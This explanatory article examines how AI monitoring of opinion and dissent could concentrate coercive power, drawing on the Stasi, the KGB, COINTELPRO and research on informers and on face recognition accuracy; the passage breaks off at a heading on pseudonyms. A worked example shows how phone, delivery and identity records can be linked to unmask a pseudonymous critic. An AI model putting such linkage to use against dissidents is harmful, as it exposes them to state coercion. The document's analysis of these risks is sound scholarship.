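# AI monitoring of public opinion and dissent, and how it concentrates coercive power

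## Why rulers need to know who opposes them

AI monitoring of public opinion and dissent is the use of artificial intelligence by those in power to learn what people think of them and who opposes them. Dissent here means any opposition to those in power, whether held privately or expressed through speech, organising or protest. Rulers looked for dissent long before computers, using informers, opened letters and card files. The best-known example is the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. AI adds software that can read text, recognise faces and search records with little human help. The main concern is its effect on coercive power, the ability to make people comply by detaining, punishing or threatening them.

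### Why nobody rules alone

Arresting a strike leader takes the cooperation of many people. Somebody has to know his name and address, an officer has to go to his door, a guard has to hold him and a clerk has to file the papers. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn him. A ruler also needs everybody else to keep working and paying taxes unsupervised, because no state has enough officers to watch them all.

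The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to win over his soldiers.

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) bases a theory of resistance on the same observation. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). All six depend on cooperation, including sanctions, because other people have to carry them out. Sharp concedes that a ruler can often use loyal police against the rest of the population. But he adds that rulers need more help as their control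 becomes more extensive and detailed, a claim that AI puts in doubt.

The theory is almost true by definition if everybody withdraws cooperation at once, but the harder question is how people come to do so together. Sharp says they need independent bodies such as unions, churches and parties, which he calls "loci of power". *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay on his work, describes these bodies as a counterweight to the ruler that is strongest when they are numerous and widely spread. Sharp says a unified ruling minority can deal with its subjects one by one where these bodies are missing, but to do so it has to know who those subjects are.

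Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Hannah Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs the secret police and its net of informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change that. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she cited forecasts that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which did not happen. AI monitoring could reduce a ruler's dependence on people in another way, by making many informers unnecessary while soldiers remain human.

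### Threats from the public and from insiders

A ruler can lose power to the public, through protest, strikes or revolt, or to his own side, when generals stage a coup, allies defect or troops refuse an order. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Of those 303, insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign armies removed the other 36.

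These figures show how rulers fell, which is a poor guide to how much danger each threat posed. A ruler who fears crowds spends heavily on police, and if the police succeed, no uprising enters the data. The data also end before the Arab uprisings of 2011. In practice, the two threats also overlap. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, called a rally in Bucharest in December 1989 to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd turned on him. Protest then spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within days he was dead. Svolik presents this as a popular uprising, but the army's refusal helped it succeed.

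So a ruler has reason to watch his own officials at least as closely as the public. If he does this well, everyone else is worse off. Svolik argues that the only effective deterrent against a dictator who grabs more power is his allies' threat to replace him. A dictator who gets away with several such grabs may become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Because plotters depend on secrecy, a ruler who could detect every plot early would be safer, and his allies' threat would no longer restrain him.

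### Hidden opinions

People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a political preference in public that differs from one's private preference. In Kuran's model, a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that maximizes R(y) + N(y | x). R is the reward or punishment for expressing y, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The person ignores their own effect on the outcome, because one voice among millions hardly changes it. So when the opposition looks larger, people need less private dislike of the government to join it.

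A hypothetical example shows why this produces surprises. Ten clerks in an office all dislike the regime. One will speak out even if nobody else does. Two will speak once they see two others doing so, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine people speaking, respectively. The first clerk speaks, nobody follows, and the office looks loyal. Now suppose a private grievance makes one of the two clerks who needed to see two speakers willing to speak after seeing only one. She joins the first clerk, which prompts her colleague to join, and each new speaker prompts the next until all ten are speaking. A poll answered honestly would have found ten opponents both before and after the grievance.

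Kuran's historical cases fit the pattern. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, was telling close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. A few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin said in Switzerland that his generation would probably die before revolution came to Russia. Kuran chose these revolutions because they surprised people, and he grants that other changes come slowly and in plain view. His cases therefore show that hidden opposition can be very large, but not how often it is. *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

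That prediction may hold even if rulers get better at reading opinion. In the office, a ruler who learned everyone's private view would still not know how many others each clerk needs to see speak before speaking too. But a ruler who found and removed the one clerk willing to speak first would prevent the whole sequence, even without knowing those numbers.

### The dictator's dilemma

The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare tell him, and the less he knows about whether they support him. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argues that dictators' enormous power over their people cannot give them "the minds of their subjects". His example is Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and took the prizes that Greek cities sent him as proof that Greeks understood music. Wintrobe concluded that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid.

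Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) formalised this argument in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* and found that its conclusion holds only under some conditions. In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as the noise at a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers, while an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer too. If the probability that he is popular is p before the rally, it is p / (p + (1 − p)q) after cheers. But repression also helps the ruler by making it cheaper to call out the security forces, since they are already on the payroll.

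To illustrate how the two effects interact, suppose p is 30% and the opposition rises up whenever it thinks the ruler is more than 40% likely to be unpopular.

- In a mild regime, with q at 20%, cheers raise the chance that he is truly popular to 68%. The opposition stays at home and he needs no troops.
- In a harsher one, with q at 50%, cheers raise it only to 46%. The opposition will rise unless troops are out, and if calling them is still expensive he gambles on the cheers. He loses the gamble slightly more than half the time. Gehlbach and colleagues put Ceaușescu's mistake here.
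- In a very harsh one, with q at 90%, cheers tell him almost nothing (32%). Troops are now so cheap that he calls them every time, needed or not, and survives.

The most repressive ruler therefore knows the least about his opposition. He still stays in power, but he pays for troops he may not need.

In the model, both sides have the same information, but monitoring could change that. If the ruler alone learned whether he was popular, he could keep the troops in barracks when he was and call them out when he was not. In the model's middle case, if staying in power adds 1 to his return and calling out the troops subtracts 0.6, this knowledge alone raises his expected return from 0.46 to at least 0.68, without any extra police.

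A better-informed ruler will not necessarily frighten people less. Gehlbach and colleagues study a different remedy, elections that the ruler partly controls, which can persuade the opposition that he has real support. The journal version of their paper, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), concludes that managing information in this way can allow more repression. Accurate information also does not guarantee sensible decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents another formal model, in which repression raises the stakes for a dictator until he values loyalty in his staff above competence. The paper argues that better-informed subordinates then typically have no chance to stop a disastrous choice.

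### From a record to an arrest

Rulers can monitor public opinion without monitoring individuals. An anonymous survey of a thousand people can show a ruler that half the capital has turned against him without identifying anyone to arrest. Communist governments ran such surveys and kept the results from the public. According to *Now out of Never*, every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Monitoring individuals gives a ruler names, but it can also make surveys less accurate, because people who suspect that their answers can be traced to them start giving false ones.

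To get from information to coercion, a government has to take several steps, and AI might change each of them:

1. Collect records. AI may make recorded speech, video and scanned paper searchable, where earlier governments stored far more than anyone had time to look through.
2. Tie the records to persons. AI may match a face, a voice or a misspelt name to one individual across separate databases.
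3. Infer opinions. A language model, an AI system trained on text that can read, classify, summarise and write it, may judge from someone's posts whether he supports the government, which used to take a human reader.
4. Flag people. Software may score everyone in a population for suspicion and send the highest scores to the police, who no longer have to wait for a tip.
5. Act. Better lists may let the police detain a few organisers and leave the crowd alone, and machines may take over part of the work.
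6. Watch those who act. The same tools may show a ruler which officers fail to carry out orders and which generals have begun to meet in private, and the replacement of such people by machines is what makes AI-enabled coups conceivable.

The claim to test is that cheaper monitoring puts coercive power in fewer people's hands. If software does the work of informers, readers and file clerks, a ruler can get the same information without depending on their cooperation. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, goes further and predicts that unmanned vehicles will give autocrats cheap and loyal weapons against protesters. It also acknowledges that the data and technical means to investigate dissidents have existed for decades, and argues that AI changes the scale of such investigations.

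The claim that AI monitoring concentrates coercive power could be wrong for at least two reasons. Watching people may become easy while arresting, guarding and trying them still takes as many willing people as before. Or the few engineers and officers who run the system may gain the leverage that thousands of informers lost, leaving the ruler dependent on them instead. The number of checks on power that remain is therefore a better measure than the number of people under watch. A check is any person, institution or practical need that can stop a ruler or make an abuse harder to carry out. How long a loss of checks would last is a separate question, and some writers fear lock-in, a political order so stable that nobody can undo it.

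### Why democracies face the same question

Elected governments also have police, records and critics, but they suffer much less from the dictator's dilemma. According to a review of Wintrobe's book by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he argues that this is because people in democracies can state their preferences without fear of punishment and can vote out leaders who break promises. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Democracies hold secret ballots regularly, so their governments learn the population's mood from every election. AI monitoring would mostly tell them who holds which views, which secret ballots conceal.

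People in democracies also hide their opinions. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran listed Brexit and Donald Trump's election as surprises alongside the Russian and Iranian revolutions. The comparison is loose, because pollsters can miss a result by sampling badly even when everyone answers honestly.

The tools that democracies already use provide more direct evidence. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence-plate readers and British vans with live facial recognition. They found the same features that make repression easier in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected strong differences. These features appeared in varying combinations: administrative data pooled for policing and punishment, gaps in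 regulation, staff who do not follow the rules on human oversight, and software that encodes protected traits such as membership of a minority. The comparison is qualitative and covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it shows that these features occur in democracies but not how common they are or how often they lead to abuse. But a government that loses an election hands its databases and software to the winner, who may use them for other purposes.

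## How secret police watched populations before AI

Before AI, a government that wanted to know what particular people thought had to use other people to find out. East Germany put more effort into this than almost any other state, and enough of its records survive for historians to check what that effort produced. Its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, served the ruling communist party, the SED. The Stasi opened mail, tapped telephones, ran informers and conducted criminal investigations of political opponents.

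### How many people it took

The Stasi had just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1988, according to the BStU, the German agency that took over its records. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so there was one employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. Older accounts give about 174,000 informers. The higher figure is a revision by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

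Even so, 189,000 is a count of files. In 2013 another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, objected that it included two doubtful groups: people who lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings, and "societal collaborators", mostly party members whose dealings with the Stasi were often close to official business. The archive's researchers then examined files of both kinds, and the BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) gives the results. Of 502 usable files on secret flats, 245 involved no informer, often because Stasi officers had rented the flat themselves under a cover story. The other 257 concerned civilians who had agreed to help, and 71 of those files also contained reports. Among 144 societal collaborators in Nordhausen district, 51 reported only on matters at work and 13 had files with no reports, but 43 also reported on their private surroundings.

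The archive kept its total of 189,000 because it saw no precise way to subtract the doubtful cases and suspected that the sample of flats was skewed. Stasi officers destroyed files in 1989 and may have begun with those on real helpers. The archive was more concerned that the Stasi's statistics always included many informers who had stopped reporting. The number of people actually informing at any one time must have been considerably lower than that, though nobody can say by how much.

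Informers were also more concentrated in the army than in the country as a whole. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, the department that watched the army had 22,585 informers in 1987, for just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff. That is about one for every 13 people, six times the national density, although some of these informers did not belong to the army. The Stasi watched the police as well. Its central department for them grew from 38 staff in 1958 to 319 in 1989, and another 774 officers did this work in the regions, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Fear of disloyalty cannot be the whole explanation, because armies hold military secrets, but the pattern is what one would expect if the rulers knew that insiders overthrow more dictators than crowds do.

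### Recruiting an informer and building a file

To recruit an informer, a Stasi officer usually began by identifying a group he knew too little about, such as a parish or a circle of friends. He looked for somebody who already belonged to it, secretly checked that person's background and then arranged a conversation. Stasi guidelines listed the motives to appeal to: political conviction, personal advantage, or the wish to make up for an offence, which in practice could mean blackmail. A new informer normally signed a pledge, chose an alias and started meeting the officer in a secret flat.

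In practice, recruitment was often less formal. Only about a third of the societal collaborators in Nordhausen had signed a pledge, and the BStU found that officers often did without an alias. Many of these collaborators were deputy heads of local institutions, because the Stasi could talk to the heads through official channels. Officers also liked recruiting party members, so much that a 1968 directive told them to use party members as regular informers only in exceptional cases. Party members were presumably easier to recruit, but dissidents would be less likely to confide in them.

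This is a principal-agent problem, in which a superior struggles to get subordinates to do what he wants because he cannot see what they do. An officer could fill his quota with loyal people who heard nothing useful, and his superiors would see only that he had met it. Thomson, in *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression*, argues more generally that officers' ambitions shape how much a security agency can watch. He tests this on an administrative reform in communist Poland that duplicated security headquarters, creating more senior posts for officers to compete for.

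The Stasi built its files on people in stages. *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, a book about the informers, describes the "personal check" (OPK, from its German initials). Officers used it to test a suspicion that someone had broken the law, to find people hostile to the state, or to vet people in positions they might misuse. If the check turned up enough, it could lead to an "operational case" (OV). Informers then befriended the target or exploited a friendship they already had.

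Suppose a teacher tells her colleagues she wants to emigrate, and one of them mentions it to his Stasi handler. The handler looks her up in the card index and asks the informant for more. He has the postal department open her letters and copy the interesting ones, then writes a report for his superior, who decides whether to open a case. By this point several people have worked for weeks on one teacher, and none of them has yet taken action against her.

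An operational case could end in a trial, but in its later decades the Stasi often preferred *Zersetzung* (literally "decomposition"), which meant disrupting a person's life or a group's work while hiding the state's role. A 1976 Stasi directive recommended damaging a target's reputation with a mixture of true and false claims, arranging failures at work, and stirring up suspicion among friends. An officer might have a dissident passed over for promotion and then start a rumour that he was a Stasi informer. If that succeeded, his friends dropped him and he had nobody to accuse. The method required detailed knowledge of the victim and the cooperation of several people around him, so the Stasi could not use it on everyone who complained.

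Secrecy mattered because East Germany depended on Western loans and cared about its reputation abroad. This made foreign journalists one of the few remaining checks on the state's power. Their presence limited what the Stasi could do during the local elections of May 1989, which Walter Süß describes in his history of the Stasi's last decade, part of the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. The Stasi knew that civil rights activists planned to observe the count, but Erich Mielke, the minister who had run it since 1957, had ordered that outsiders must not notice its countermeasures. The Stasi could not hide them in East Berlin, where many Western journalists worked, and the activists went ahead and showed that the authorities had falsified the result on a massive scale. In Leipzig, where few foreign reporters could see what happened, the authorities temporarily detained 72 people.

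### Warnings, lists and disruption elsewhere

The Soviet KGB often warned people instead of prosecuting them, which took much less work and created no martyrs. In *profilaktika*, or preventive work, an officer summoned someone who had, for example, passed round a banned text, made it clear that the KGB knew, and pressed him to admit his mistake. From late 1972 the KGB could also issue a formal written warning, which a court could take into account if he offended again. By its own count, the KGB warned about 121,000 people between 1967 and 1974, many times the number it prosecuted for political offences in those years. But it had to hear of minor dissent early, so it needed informers almost everywhere.

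China still uses informers on a large scale. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates from local government publications that roughly 1% of the population informs for the authorities, which on paper is close to the Stasi's proportion. The police also keep lists of "key" persons, who include former prisoners and drug users as well as dissidents, persistent petitioners and members of banned religious groups. Neighbourhood officials and local police visit these people and watch them more closely around sensitive dates, such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

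Pei calls China's system "distributed surveillance". The Communist Party divides the work among the ordinary police, a specialised political police, the Ministry of State Security and bodies such as universities, and party committees coordinate them. No single agency holds enough information and force to threaten the leadership, as an agency like the Stasi or KGB might. The system therefore needs very many people to take part. Pei argues that cameras and software have strengthened this organisation without replacing it, so China is weak evidence that a state could watch its population this way with few people.

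The United States had a far smaller political police, but it sometimes used similar methods. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO, first against the Communist Party and later against civil rights leaders, black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to spouses and employers and set members of the same movement against each other. In 1964 the FBI posted Martin Luther King a recording from his hotel rooms with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. These methods closely resembled *Zersetzung*, though the FBI did not serve a one-party state and its targets could still publish, sue and vote.

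Activists exposed the FBI's domestic surveillance in March 1971 by breaking into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sending its files to newspapers. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Its final report found that FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 and built from them a computerised index of about 1.5 million names. The United States had courts, newspapers and an elected legislature throughout, but they could not check programmes they did not know about.

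Church was more worried about what might come next. He said on American television in August 1975 that the government had developed technology for intercepting messages abroad and could turn it on Americans at any time. "There would be no place to hide," he said. He thought a future dictator could use it to make resistance impossible. This was a warning about what the technology could do, as the committee had found serious abuses but no dictatorship. His reasoning did not depend on anyone having bad intentions in 1975, because a later government would inherit the system built for use against foreign enemies.

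### What informers did to trust and protest

Two groups of economists and political scientists have used secret police records to measure how surveillance affected the people under it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares trust and economic outcomes after reunification in 1990 between parts of East Germany that had many informers per head and parts that had few.

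Simply comparing places with many informers to places with few would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor. But its regional headquarters had some freedom in how they ran their networks, so the number of informers per head could change sharply at a regional border even where living conditions on both sides were much the same. Lichter and his co-authors therefore compared places along these borders. They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the number of informers but should have no other influence on the outcome.

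They found that a higher density of informers lowered trust in other people and in institutions, and that the difference persisted after the Stasi had gone. Lichter and colleagues also found lower incomes, more exposure to unemployment and less self-employment. The main weakness is that the borders used for comparison also separated regional party leaderships, which could have differed in other ways that affected trust or jobs. If the findings hold, the informers did lasting damage, and people who distrust their neighbours are harder to organise against any government.

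In the second study, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) examined whether surveillance kept people quiet at the time. They used declassified personnel records from communist Poland to see where secret police officers worked. They compared this with individual acts of resistance and with protests organised by Solidarity, the independent trade union that helped bring the regime down in 1989. Communities more exposed to officers were more likely to protest but committed less sabotage.

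Here too, the police may have sent more agents to places where unrest was already likely. To address this, Hager and Krakowski looked at Catholic priests whom the regime had corrupted. *Does Surveillance Work?*, their plain-language account of the research, explains that priests helped hire secret police agents in the 1950s, and argues that whether a community had a corruptible priest was largely chance. Protest was still higher where such priests had brought in more surveillance.

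That argument fails if a corrupted priest affected protest in some other way, for instance by angering his parishioners or depriving them of a safe place to meet. Hager and Krakowski (2024) also corrected three errors in the article, so the corrected version is the better source for exact estimates.

One proposed explanation is that where nobody knew whom to trust, people had a reason to show openly which side they were on, which made it easier to act together. This would weaken preference falsification, the practice of hiding one's real views in public. However, the police seem to have deterred sabotage, which a person can do alone and in secret. Both results concern officers who were physically present in a community. The effect on protest may not carry over to software that reads people's messages without their noticing, because they have less to be angry about.

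### Why the Stasi did not save its state

*Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi* is Münkel's (2024) edition of the secret reports that the Stasi sent to East Germany's party leadership in autumn 1989. She concludes that the Stasi had a very precise picture of the public mood, the opposition and the wave of emigration. It had placed informers in all the new opposition groups and often tapped their leaders' telephones. The party failed to respond adequately, but not for lack of information from the secret police. The reports fit poorly with the dictator's dilemma, which would suggest that the leaders fell because they did not know how unpopular they were.

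The Stasi's reports had a serious bias. Its leaders had formed their views at the height of the Cold War, and many reports blamed unrest on Western infiltration. This tendency grew stronger again in September 1989, as the regime was collapsing. Yet apart from their standard praise for government policy, the reports on public opinion gave much the same causes of unrest as historians do now: shortages, the ban on travel, dishonest media, and the example of reform in Poland and the Soviet Union.

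Those reports had few readers. The Stasi's evaluation group wrote 239 domestic reports in 1989, and Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of them before he lost power in October. The reports on public opinion went mainly to the Stasi's own leadership until the crisis was well under way. After the mass demonstrations of early October, the group prepared a long report for members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, but the group's head circulated it only within the Stasi. Münkel compared the reports with the Politburo's minutes and found only one meeting in 1989 that referred directly to a report. Honecker's handwritten notes show that he looked at the reports he received, but it is unknown whether he took them seriously.

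Sometimes the leaders refused to hear bad news. At a Politburo meeting on 5 September, while thousands of East Germans were escaping through Hungary, Mielke offered to present the causes within days. Günter Mittag, standing in for the sick Honecker, put him off indefinitely. The paper Mielke had in mind was devastating, according to the Bundesarchiv history. It described people who had been active in society but were now worn out and resigned, and most of them were not enemies of the state. More than 41,000 people left illegally that month.

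On 3 October Honecker closed the border with Czechoslovakia, although the Stasi warned of the consequences. People turned back there fought the police in nearby Dresden, and others joined them. The clashes went on for days while the security forces became increasingly demoralised. Local party leaders eventually negotiated a peaceful end with the help of clergymen, although the regional Stasi chief resisted.

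The next test came in Leipzig, where demonstrations had taken place every Monday for weeks. The city's party leaders, police and Stasi intended to break up the one on 9 October by force, but about 70,000 people came, from every part of society. Dispersing a crowd that large was risky, and the local leaders would not try it without explicit backing from Berlin. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, should have given them an answer, but he was busy with a plot to change Honecker's course. The backing never came, so the police let the march go ahead, and the demonstrators controlled the streets from then on.

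Mielke had changed his position too. On the morning of 8 October he ordered his officers to break up all demonstrations. By the afternoon he knew about the plot and did not object to a peaceful settlement in Dresden. On 17 October the Politburo removed Honecker, and according to notes from the meeting, Mielke said that they could not start shooting with tanks. According to the Bundesarchiv history, the deciding factor for him was fear that unrest would spread to the factories, a risk he knew about from his own ministry's reports.

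Something similar happened in Bulgaria, where the plotters who overthrew the communist leader Todor Zhivkov found the courage to act after reading security service reports of growing discontent. In both countries, surveillance reports reached the ruler's colleagues as well as the ruler, and helped them decide to remove him. If only the ruler received such reports, he would be harder to remove, but nobody around him would understand the danger.

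East Germany had faced an earlier popular revolt in June 1953. Its leaders had much poorer information then, but the government survived because Soviet troops crushed the revolt. The leaders set up the Stasi's regular reporting system in response. In 1989 they had excellent information, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was urging reform and advised against force. At least in East Germany, the government's survival depended more on soldiers willing to fire than on knowing who was in the crowd.

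### Which limits were technological

Labour was the most obvious limit on surveillance, and much of that labour was needed because of the technology of the time. The department watching the army had 2,223 posts, about half of them for officers who ran informers, an average of around 20 informers each. Each officer had to meet his informers in secret, write up what they told him and decide what deserved attention. Machines could take over much of the listening, copying and searching, but they would help less where an informer had to win somebody's confidence.

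The Stasi was also limited by how much it could read, and it deliberately made this limit worse. Its central card indexes kept names separate from case details so that a clerk with one card could not find out who was behind an alias. This protected informers but slowed every search. A single searchable database would be much faster, but it would also let one disloyal employee copy everything.

Distorted reports had several causes, and technology could remove only some of them. A ruler with direct access to messages or survey answers would not depend on an official to decide what he may see. But somebody would still have to choose what counts as hostile, and the Stasi's analysts could have gone on looking for Western plots even with better tools. Better reports would not have helped with Mittag either, because he did not want to see the ones he had. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*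 argues that communist states could easily set up institutions to collect information from people against their will, but that fewer of them persuaded people to provide it voluntarily, for example in letters of complaint. Dimitrov considers voluntary information essential for dealing with discontent before it becomes open. People write such letters only while they expect an answer, and a machine that reads messages cannot create that expectation.

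Information had little to do with whether the people with weapons stayed loyal. On 13 November 1989, days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, Stasi chief Erich Mielke told parliament that he loved all people. Dozens of groups of his staff wrote letters of protest, one complaining that he had exposed the ministry to ridicule. In early December, angry citizens began occupying Stasi offices across the country to stop officers destroying files. The officers had orders from Berlin to defend the buildings, but they made no serious attempt to do so anywhere.

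## Collecting records and tying them to named people

The Stasi had to create most of its records itself. Today phones, shops, banks and websites produce comparable records in ordinary business. A government that wants to know who opposes it can demand, buy or intercept these records. It then has to work out which person each record describes.

### What each source reveals

| Source | What it reveals | What it usually leaves out |
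|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition | Who was in a place at a given time | People who cover their faces or whose photograph is not on file |
| Number-plate readers | Where a car went and when | Who was driving |
| Phone location | Where a phone spends its nights and days, and which phones travel together | Who was carrying it |
| Internet traffic inspection | Which sites and apps a connection uses, and any unencrypted content | The content of encrypted messages |
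| Social media | Stated opinions, contacts and photographs | Opinions people keep to themselves, and the name behind a pseudonym |
| Payments | Purchases, donations and travel | Anything bought with cash |
| Identity registers | Legal name, date of birth, photograph and address | Opinions, and recent changes of address |
| Data brokers | Phone locations, shopping habits and other commercial records, sold in bulk | Often, how the seller got the data and how accurate it is |

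Few of these records show dissent on their own. A license plate reader beside a square records both protesters' and shoppers' cars. Identity registers contain no opinions, but they are very important for coercion because they supply the names and addresses police need to make arrests. Inspecting internet traffic requires equipment inside the network, which governments can buy from companies such as China's Geedge Networks.

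Removing the names from location data does little to make it anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. A home, a workplace and two protests would supply four such points.

### Joining records to find a name

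Record linkage means deciding which entries in separate databases belong to the same person. The police might want to identify somebody who criticises the government from a pseudonymous account.

1. The posts show that the writer attended two protests and once complained about a bookcase that arrived broken.
2. Location data shows 4,000 phones near the first protest and 3,000 near the second. Only 200 phones appear in both lists.
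3. A delivery company's records show that one of those 200 phone numbers belongs to a customer who received a bookcase that week. The entry gives the name A. Novak and the address of a block of flats.
4. The police look for A. Novak in the identity register, which gives a full name, a date of birth and a photograph.

The third step uses exact matching, linking records that have the same phone number in both databases. It is fast and easy to check, but it misses a true match if a clerk mistyped one digit, and it produces a false match if the number has a new owner.

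The fourth step needs probabilistic matching, because the delivery company does not know its customers' identity numbers. For each detail on which two entries agree, the software calculates how many times as likely that agreement is if the entries describe the same person as if they describe different people. Suppose the register covers a million adults, and true matches agree on the surname 95% of the time, while one stranger in 500 has the same surname. Agreement on the surname is then 475 times as likely for a true match as for a stranger. If true matches agree on the address 85% of the time, and 50 of the million adults live in the block, agreement on the address is 17,000 times as likely. The odds that any particular entry is the customer start at 1 to a million. Multiplying them by both figures, or about 8 million in total, raises them to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

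That calculation treats surname and address as independent, but relatives who live together often share a surname. If Anna Novak lives with her daughter Alena, the software gives each of them an 89% chance of being the customer, though at most one of them can be. A date of birth would distinguish them if the delivery company had one.

Now suppose that Alena wrote the posts but her mother, Anna, pays for the phone and the delivery account, so the police conclude that Anna wrote them. They add the posts to Anna's file, and software that scores people for suspicion raises her score. A search of her contacts turns up colleagues who have never met Alena, and a face search with Anna's photograph finds her at a market near one of the protests. An official who opens the file sees several systems pointing to Anna, though the case against her rests on one phone number. The chance of error also grows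 with each link in the chain. If each of three links is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

### Searching for a face

Sometimes the police have only a picture of a person. Face recognition software turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software on many photographs so that two pictures produce similar vectors if they show the same person and dissimilar ones if they don't. The software compares the new vector with those in a gallery, a stored collection of known faces such as passport photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It reports the people whose scores reach a decision threshold.

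Each extra person in the gallery is another chance that a stranger looks similar enough. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the probability that two different people score above the threshold, and let N be the number of people in the gallery. The American standards agency NIST gives the probability that a search for someone who is not in the gallery will produce at least one false match:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

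While the chance of a false match is small, it is roughly the number of people in the gallery times the false match rate, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the false matches. If the rate is one in ten million, a gallery of 10,000 people gives a false match in 0.1% of such searches, a gallery of a million in 9.5%, and a gallery of 12 million in 70%. An operator can raise the match threshold to prevent this, but the program will then miss more of the people it should find. The formula fits most search programs, though a significant minority work differently and need testing at full scale. In slides on identity databases, NIST also names twins and family members as obstacles to detecting duplicate entries, and expects that people will still have to compare faces.

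The best programs rarely miss anyone when the photographs are good. NIST ranks them by how often they miss a person who is in the gallery, with false positives fixed at three in every 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% in the July 2024 results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims first place in the August 2026 round, including searches of 12 million police photographs, and says it has cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it does not give the remaining error rate in its announcement. Another vendor, ROC, claims to have searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds, so search speed is unlikely to limit a government.

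Street cameras produce worse pictures, because people walk past, look down and stand far away. NIST tests this separately. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage, much of it showing actors who moved through various settings:

| Setting | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
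|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| News footage | 935 | 100 in 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

The improvement makes older warnings about face recognition in crowds out of date, but these galleries are small. At the same threshold, a search of 12 million people would produce roughly 250 times as many false matches as a search of the 48,000 in the concourse test. The news footage was hardest because its subjects often turned away from the camera and the gallery pictures varied in quality. In another test, with cooperative subjects and long lenses, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres but much less accurate at 650. Blur and low resolution can also increase false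 matches, so a bad picture may lead police to the wrong person or to no one.

Operators may also choose cheaper software or set the match threshold carelessly. Hom and colleagues cite Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission said the chain's system generated thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using such systems for five years.

### Finding the writer behind a pseudonym

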